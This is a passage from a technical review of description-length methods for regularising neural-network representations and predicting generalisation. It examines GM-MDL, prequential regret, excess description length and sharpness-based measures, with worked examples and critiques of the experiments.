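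### The likeness to attention

In a transformer's attention layers, each token has a query vector, which the layer compares with the key vectors of other tokens. The layer's output for that token is an average of those tokens' value vectors, weighted in proportion to exp(query · key / √d), where d is the number of coordinates in each query and key.

The responsibilities in the lossy method have a similar form. If all the centres are equally far from the origin and the variances are fixed, then

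γ_m is proportional to α_m · exp(2 μ_x · μ_m / √d)

with the encoder mean in the role of the query and the component's centre in the role of the key. (The published formula lacks the 2, which the squared distance between the two means produces.) Sefidgaran and colleagues call this a weighted attention mechanism that emerges naturally from the method.

The likeness to attention is less surprising than it looks, because any mixture of Gaussians with equal variances has responsibilities of this exponential form. The √d comes from Sefidgaran and colleagues' choice to set the variance of the added noise to √d/2. Unlike attention, the method has no learned matrices to produce queries and keys. The main difference is that an attention layer passes its weighted average to the next layer, whereas the responsibilities affect only the prior and the penalty and are not passed to the decoder.

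### Does the learned prior improve accuracy?

Sefidgaran and colleagues compared the regularisers on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, USPS (9,298 handwritten digits) and INTEL (about 24,000 landscape photographs in six classes). They used two encoders, a small network with four convolutional layers and a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet. The decoder was a single linear layer. The table shows test accuracy averaged over five runs.

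| Encoder and data | No regulariser | VIB | CDVIB | GM-MDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.612 | 0.626 | 0.649 | 0.681 |
| Small network, USPS | 0.948 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.963 |
| Small network, INTEL | 0.756 | 0.759 | 0.763 | 0.776 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.835 | 0.848 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0.454 | 0.458 | 0.463 | 0.497 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, and GM-MDL's lead over CDVIB is usually larger than CDVIB's lead over VIB. On CIFAR-10 with the small network, GM-MDL is 6.9 percentage points better than no regulariser and 3.2 better than CDVIB.

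The baselines are low, however. Without a regulariser, the pretrained ResNet18 classified 82.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Dziugaite and colleagues reached about 84% with the smaller ResNet-20, using ordinary training and no data augmentation, and the CIFAR-10 network that Bazinet and colleagues certified reached 94%. The table also has no results for common regularisers such as dropout and weight decay. It is therefore unclear how much GM-MDL would help a well-tuned network, or one much larger than ResNet18.

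The choice of β also favours the regularised networks. Sefidgaran and colleagues tried several values between 0 and 1 and reported the best average test accuracy for each method, so they chose β on the test set. This should not affect the comparison among the three regularisers much, although GM-MDL has more settings to adjust than VIB.

All the GM-MDL runs used 20 components per class, so the results do not show whether several components are better than one. The gain over CDVIB could come partly from the better initialisation, the larger amount of added noise or the soft assignment of images to components.

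GM-MDL also takes extra computation at every step. Sefidgaran and colleagues suggest applying the penalty only in the first part of training, or to a lower-dimensional projection of the representations.

### Several encoders with one prior

*Multiview Representation Learning via Distributed Joint Latent Space Structuring* (Sefidgaran, Krasnowski and Zaidi, 2025) extends the method to several encoders that each receive a different view of the same object, such as the left and right halves of a photograph. The encoders cannot communicate, but they all send their representations to one decoder. The paper first considers giving each encoder its own Gaussian mixture, but anything two encoders have in common then adds to the penalty twice.

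Suppose a class forms two distant, equally common clusters in each of two views, and an object in the first cluster of one view is always in the first cluster of the other. With separate priors, the two representations take one bit each. A joint prior can put half its weight on each matching pair of clusters, so the two take one bit together.

The joint prior is a mixture in which each component combines one Gaussian from every view. The encoders send their divergences to a central server, which calculates the responsibilities and returns the weights each encoder needs to update its own Gaussians. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of views. With five Gaussians per view and eight views, each class has 390,625 combinations.

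Sefidgaran and colleagues also prove a bound that is tighter when the representations of different views are correlated. They conclude that encoders may generalise better if they extract overlapping information, although one might expect them to do better by each extracting different information.

In the experiments, the joint prior did better than a separate VIB penalty for each view. With two lightly distorted copies of each CIFAR-10 image, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 67.5%. With eight heavily distorted copies, it rose from 44.7% to 52.9%. In predicting people's ages from photographs, the mean squared error on normalised ages fell only from 0.486 to 0.478.

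These tests suit a method that rewards overlap, because every view came from the same image. The main comparison also omits separate Gaussian mixtures for each view, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from using a joint prior. The work comes from the group that designed GM-MDL, so it is not an independent replication.

### Is the learned prior still symmetric?

The bounds on MDL(Q) require a symmetric prior. CDVIB's prior is symmetric with one Gaussian per class but only approximately symmetric with more, as Sefidgaran and colleagues acknowledge, because each image's own representation determines which Gaussian describes it.

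GM-MDL uses the same mixture for every image of a class, so exchanging representations leaves the joint probability unchanged once the mixture is fixed. But the mixture's parameters come only from the training half of the pool, so swapping some training and ghost examples before training would change the mixture. Sefidgaran and colleagues therefore write that their method "slightly violates the symmetry condition".

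This may be stricter than their theorem requires, since a symmetric prior can depend on both samples and on the trained encoder. A mixture fitted to the training half seems to qualify, as long as MDL(Q) includes the description length of the ghost half under the same mixture.

If the mixture breaks the symmetry, neither of the two extensions for such priors clearly covers it. The noise in step 4 does not by itself make the choice of prior differentially private, because Gaussian noise sets no fixed limit on how much one training example can change the probability of extreme outcomes.

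Sefidgaran and colleagues describe the penalty for "almost symmetric" priors as small, but it is small only if large violations of symmetry are almost impossible. With 50,000 examples, the bound starts to loosen once the probability of such violations exceeds about 10^(−43,425). They leave it to future work to measure how far the trained mixture deviates from symmetry.

### The missing ghost half

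More seriously, the penalty covers only half of MDL(Q). All three regularisers leave out the ghost representations because no ghost sample is available during training.

The omission matters most when a network memorises. Suppose each training image gets one of ten class labels at random. A large enough encoder can still learn to map every training image to its label's cluster. Let the noise have a standard deviation of 1, the ten cluster centres be ten standard deviations apart, and the prior for each class be a Gaussian that matches its cluster. The table compares this network with one that has learned real classes and misclassifies 10% of new images. Description lengths are in bits per training image.

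| | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0% | 0% |
| Error on new images | 10% | 90% |
| Training half of the description length | 0 | 0 |
| Ghost half, with the same prior | 7.2 | 64.9 |
| Both halves, with the best mixture of the ten clusters for each class | 0.9 | 4.8 |

The two networks have the same training loss, with or without the penalty. Every training representation matches its prior exactly, so it takes no bits to describe, whether the label is real or random. The networks differ only in the ghost half, where an image in the wrong cluster takes 50 nats to describe. This happens to 10% of new images in one network and 90% in the other.

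The last row shows that the full description length does distinguish the two networks. The first network's is 0.9 bits per training image, so the 2025 bound limits its error on new images to about 65%, ignoring the bound's smaller terms. The second network's is 4.8 bits, which makes the bound vacuous, as it should be.

The problem would remain even if an analyst fixed ten class centres before training instead of learning the prior. The encoder could still send each training image to the centre for its random label, and the training half would again take no bits. This is because the encoder has adapted to the training data, and the penalty does not measure how complex the encoder had to become.

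Sefidgaran and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the moving averages "partially" reproduce the effect of the ghost data. This is true to some extent during the first pass through the training set, when the encoder has not yet learned from the images in each new batch. From the second pass on, the encoder has already trained on every image that contributes to the average. Adding held-out images to the penalty would not solve this problem, because the encoder would then train on those too.

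VIB avoids the mismatch in this example because its prior ignores the labels. An image in the wrong cluster takes about as many bits to describe as one in the right cluster, so the training half is a fair estimate of the ghost half. But without the labels, every description has to include the 3.3 bits that identify the class. The two halves together therefore take at least 6.6 bits per training image, which makes the bound vacuous for both networks.

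## Does a measured description length track the gap in trained networks?

Sefidgaran and colleagues do not report MDL(Q) for any trained network, so their experiments cannot show whether it rises and falls with the generalisation gap. The prequential code gives a description length that can be measured, but this requires training the network repeatedly on growing parts of the data.

### A code with no message for the weights

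In the prequential code, the sender and the receiver start with the same untrained network, training algorithm and inputs. After decoding each block of labels, the receiver repeats the training and gets the same network that the sender will use to encode the next block, so the sender never has to send the weights.

Here is an invented example with 800 images in ten classes.

| Labels sent | Training data of the network that encodes them | Bits per label | Total bits |
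|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | None (uniform code) | 3.32 | 332 |
| 101–200 | First 100 | 2.00 | 200 |
| 201–400 | First 200 | 1.20 | 240 |
| 401–800 | First 400 | 0.70 | 280 |

The prequential code length is 1,052 bits. Suppose that the final network, trained on all 800 images, has a loss of 0.05 bits per label on those images, or 40 bits in total. The difference, 1,012 bits, is the *regret*. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, interpret it as the information that the trained weights contain about the labels, since a receiver needs 1,052 bits to recover the labels without the weights and only 40 bits with them.

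The regret depends on the whole course of learning as well as on the final network. If the losses on the second and third blocks were twice as high, the regret would rise by 440 bits even if training ended at the same weights. Large networks often do badly on the first few blocks. On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier's best network encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after 1,000 images, but it took 5,000 images for its total code length to fall below the uniform code's.

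### The variational code loses at its own game

Blier and Ollivier compared this code with the variational code, whose length is the KL divergence of the weights plus the expected loss on the labels. The table gives the bits (in thousands) needed to send all the training labels, except that the row for 32-bit weights counts only the weights.

| Code | MNIST: length | MNIST: test accuracy | CIFAR-10: length | CIFAR-10: test accuracy |
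|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Weights as 32-bit numbers | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

(The paper's running text gives slightly different variational figures.)

The prequential code was about a fifth as long as the variational code on MNIST and half as long on CIFAR-10, even though training had minimised the variational code length directly. A large KL divergence for the weights may therefore reflect an inefficient code more than a complicated network. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimiser may not have reached the best posterior, that independent Gaussians may fit the true Bayesian posterior badly, or that even the exact Bayesian code may be long. They doubt that the prior was the cause, because Gaussian priors of several widths gave similar results,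 but they did not try the mixture priors that had helped Blundell and colleagues.

The comparison also confounds the choice of code with the choice of architecture. The best variational results came from small convolutional networks, while the best prequential results came from deeper ones, which also used data augmentation and batch normalisation on CIFAR-10.

The variational code did pass one useful test. When Blier and Ollivier gave MNIST images random labels, minimising the code length drove the KL divergence to zero, and the total length converged to that of the uniform code. No code can do better on random labels, by the same counting argument that limits how many coin-toss sequences can be compressed. With real labels, about half of the total code length described the weights.

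A short prequential code can't simply replace the KL divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound, because the bound requires a prior over weights that is independent of the training inputs, and the receiver needs those inputs to rebuild the network.

### Is the regret a description of the network?

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the regret as an estimate of the final model's description length. Qiu and colleagues call this a heuristic, because no decoder can rebuild the network from that many bits. In the example above, the receiver needs all 1,052 bits to repeat the training, not just 1,012.

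The estimate also tends to be high. For language models with 100 million weights trained on two billion tokens, Qiu and colleagues found that the regret was well above the length of their requential code, a valid code for a model of similar quality. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) reports that the prequential estimate is typically several times the requential one.

Yang and colleagues try to prove this interpretation. They fix the training inputs and use as the prior the distribution of trained weights, averaged over all the labels those inputs could have had. The expected description length of the weights is then the mutual information between the labels and the weights, given the inputs. Their first theorem states that the expected regret is at least this large if the final network gives the training labels at least as much probability as an observer who knew the weights, the inputs,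 the data source and the algorithm would.

The theorem implies little about ordinary image datasets, where the image nearly determines the label. If each image has only one possible label, an observer who knows the source can work out the labels from the inputs and run the training. The description length is then zero for every algorithm, including one that memorises. The condition also fails unless the training loss is exactly zero, because this observer assigns the true labels probability one.

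### The correlation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The regret might still predict the gap, whatever it describes. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10. They combined three depths, three strengths of weight decay and three batch sizes into 27 settings, and ran each setting with four random seeds on each of five subsets of 15,000 images.

They measured the gap in both log loss and error rate, and compared the regret with quantities from earlier work. In the table, the Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures how well the two rankings agree.

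| Quantity | Pearson: loss gap | Pearson: error gap | Spearman: loss gap | Spearman: error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the weights about the training set | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Information in the representation about the input, given the label | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Information in the encoder plus information in the representation | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

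The second and third rows use the layer with the smallest value.

The most striking contrast, between the first and last rows, may have nothing to do with information. The figure for the weights comes from fitting a Gaussian to millions of weights, and Yang and colleagues attribute its poor result to that estimate. The rows also describe different networks. Yang and colleagues copied the first three rows from Kawaguchi and colleagues, who had trained their own networks with the same settings and image subsets. Yang and colleagues trained each of theirs through up to 40 blocks, starting each stage from the previous weights. Both groups left out networks with a training accuracy of 85% or less.

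On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues trained 99 networks on all 50,000 images, varying the depth, the weight decay or the dropout rate. The correlations were again above 0.9. Three networks had a negative regret. Strong weight decay had kept their training accuracy below 25%, so the final networks fitted the labels worse than the earlier networks had predicted them. A negative number cannot be an upper limit on a description length, and Yang and colleagues say their theorems do not cover these networks.

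### The regret already contains the gap

A strong correlation with the loss gap is less surprising once the regret is split into two parts. In the example, suppose that the final network's loss on new images is 0.50 bits per label. Its generalisation gap is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 bits. The 1,012 bits of regret come to 1.265 bits per image, and

1.265 = 0.45 + 0.815

The remainder, 0.815, is the average prequential loss of 1.315 bits minus the test loss of 0.50 bits. This is an identity and holds for any network:

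regret / n = generalisation gap + (prequential code length / n − test loss)

The regret and the gap are both calculated by subtracting the same training loss, so if more dropout or weight decay raises only that loss, both fall by the same amount.

The prequential code length is also a sum of losses on labels that the network has not yet trained on. In the CIFAR experiments, each block enlarged the training set by about 14%. The last block therefore held about an eighth of the images, and the network that encoded it had trained on the rest. Its loss on that block is close to an ordinary held-out estimate of the final test loss. The regret can therefore predict the gap well even if the gap is unrelated to the complexity of the weights.

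This does not make the regret less useful in practice, since computing it requires no separate test set. But the loss on the last block minus the final training loss would be a fairer baseline than the information in the weights. Yang and colleagues do not report how well that simpler estimate tracks the gap.

### Subtracting the test loss instead

The second term of the identity, multiplied by n, has a name of its own. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define the *excess description length* as the prequential code length minus n times the final network's test loss. In the example it is 1,052 − 400 = 652 bits. (The older *surplus description length* of Whitney and colleagues subtracts n times the best loss that any model in the class could achieve, which is usually unknown.)

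Donoway and colleagues wanted to tell whether fine-tuning a language model teaches it something new or brings out an ability it already had, so bits spent on memorising should not count. With random labels over ten classes, a network that keeps guessing uniformly spends 3.32 bits per label during training and still needs 3.32 bits per label on new data, so the excess is zero. If the network instead memorises the labels, its final training loss is zero and the regret is at least 3.32 bits per label on average, which correctly indicates a large gap. The excess may then be negative, because a network that has memorised random labels is often confidently wrong about new inputs. Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected excess cannot be negative if no training step raises the expected loss on new data, but training such a network does raise that loss.

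The excess description length therefore measures something different from the regret. A theorem of Donoway and colleagues splits the total improvement in expected loss on new data into two parts: the initial loss minus the average loss during training, and the excess per example. In the example, the loss on new images fell from 3.32 to 0.50 bits, with the first part accounting for about 2.01 bits of the fall and the second for 0.815. A large excess indicates that the final network is much better than the networks earlier in training, but the generalisation gap can still be large or small.

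Yang and colleagues object that the excess does not measure complexity from the training data alone, because computing it requires a test set. Anyone with the test loss can indeed compute the gap directly.

### A bound that allows every test error

Yang and colleagues also present the regret as the main ingredient of a guarantee. Their second theorem applies Blum and Langford's PAC-MDL bound to a pool of m training and n test examples. It limits the number of test errors to the largest b whose bucket probability is at least

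δ / (2 · C(m + n, m)) · 2^(−2E[R]/δ)

where E[R] is the expected regret in bits. The factor 1/C(m + n, m) is one over the number of ways to split the pool. Their prior over weights depends on the training inputs, and a prior in this bound may not depend on the split, so the code has to name the split before it describes the weights.

Naming the split uses up the whole guarantee. Suppose a network makes a training errors and gets all n test examples wrong. The bucket probability, which is the chance that a random split puts the errors in this way, is

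C(m, a) / C(m + n, n + a) = C(n + a, a) / C(m + n, m)

The numerator on the right is at least one, so this probability is never below 1/C(m + n, m). The threshold is always lower than that, because δ/2 is below one and the regret can only reduce the threshold further. The bound therefore allows a test error of 100% for any sample size, number of training errors and algorithm, even if the regret is zero.

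There are 15 ways to split six examples into four for training and two for testing. If a network gets two of the six wrong, the chance that both errors fall in the test set, leaving no training errors, is 1/15. At 95% confidence the theorem's threshold is at most 1/600, which is smaller than 1/15, so the theorem cannot rule this outcome out.

Their version for randomised algorithms has the same defect. The left-hand side of that bound is largest when there are no training errors and every test example is wrong. It then equals ln((m + n)/m), and the split term on the right is at least that large by itself.

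Even without a penalty for the split, the proof would multiply the regret by 2/δ, or 40 at 95% confidence, because it uses Markov's inequality to turn an average description length into one that holds with high probability. The 1,012 bits of regret in the example would become 40,480 bits, for only 800 training images.

Averaging the prior over all possible splits would avoid having to specify one, but Yang and colleagues' proof does not show that the regret limits the description length under such a prior. Their description length can also be zero for a network that memorises, so the split term has to reflect any memorisation. The correlation is therefore the only evidence for the regret.

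### Sharpness and complexity together

Other measures of a trained network also correlate with the gap. Jiang and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 of them on over 10,000 networks. Two of these measures combined the size of the weights with *sharpness*, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights are disturbed. Their rank correlations with the gap were only 0.36 and 0.40. The KL divergence of a Gaussian posterior from a prior centred at zero also depends on both factors, because a less sharp network tolerates more noise in its weights and smaller weights lie closer to the prior.

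Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, asked whether merging sharpness and complexity was the problem. They kept the two factors separate and looked at pairs of networks in which one network was lower on both. If the two factors explain the gap, that network should have the smaller gap. They counted how often this prediction failed across 16 combinations of measures.

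The failure rate depended heavily on how sharpness and complexity were measured. For a ResNet18 without batch normalisation, using the norm of the weights to measure complexity, the prediction failed in 49.5% of pairs when the sharpness measure used infinitely small disturbances, but in only 3.4% when the disturbances were about half the size of the weights. When Cheng and colleagues pooled four architectures, the failure rate with large disturbances was 30% for the norm of the weights and 2% for a *function norm*, the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs.

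The weights may track the gap less well than the function norm because different weights can compute the same function. In a network with ReLU units, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's weights leaves every output unchanged but alters the weight norm and the KL divergence from a Gaussian prior. The function norm stays the same because it depends only on the outputs. But it also has an advantage that has little to do with complexity, because Cheng and colleagues measured the gap in log loss. Doubling all of a network's outputs increases the function norm and roughly doubles the loss on images that the network confidently gets wrong, without changing any predicted label.

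One architecture, a WideResNet without batch normalisation, resisted every combination. Even large disturbances paired with the function norm failed in 31% of its pairs.

### Do such correlations carry over?

In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) argue that many measures fail under small changes to training that hardly affect the test error. They computed a standard PAC-Bayes measure for ResNet-50 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and got nearly the same values on all three, although the test errors differed widely. They also examined the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues (2022) and found that the KL term barely changed as the training set grew. Much of the bound's value came from the training error of the compressed network.

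A measure based on functions did better, correctly ranking two-class versions of the three datasets. It starts from the probability that random weights fit the training labels. The negative logarithm of that probability is a code length for the labels. But the measure does not depend on how the network was trained, so it cannot explain why one optimiser generalises better than another.

Zhang and Louis propose that anyone introducing a measure should vary the optimiser and learning rate, compare datasets of different difficulty, and check whether the measure keeps drifting after the training error reaches zero. Yang and colleagues report none of these tests for the regret. The regret would probably pass the dataset comparison, since harder datasets give higher losses on unseen labels. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) reports that the usefulness of such measures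 depends strongly on how the test images differ from the training images.

### Bounding, correlating and causing

A quantity can bound the gap without correlating with it. The compression bounds above are valid theorems, but a KL term that does not depend on the amount of data cannot explain why more data helps. The regret correlates strongly with the gap but gives no useful bound on it.

Neither property shows that penalising the quantity would make the gap smaller. Weight decay, batch size and depth can each affect both the regret and the gap, so Yang and colleagues' experiments do not show whether the regret itself influences the gap. Cheng and colleagues make a related distinction between explaining generalisation and regularising. Penalising the squared weights often improves test performance, even though rescaling layers makes the size of the weights an unreliable way to compare networks.

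Penalising the regret itself could easily backfire, because a worse fit to the training labels lowers it. If training in the example stopped at a loss of 0.50 bits instead of 0.05, the regret would fall by 360 bits. If the test loss stayed at 0.50, the gap would fall to zero, but the predictions on new images would be no better. The three underfitted CIFAR-100 networks are an extreme case.

The accuracy gains from GM-MDL are evidence that its penalty helps, but not that it helps by shortening the description. To test that, an experimenter would have to vary only the penalty's strength and measure the gap, the test error and both parts of the description length at each setting.
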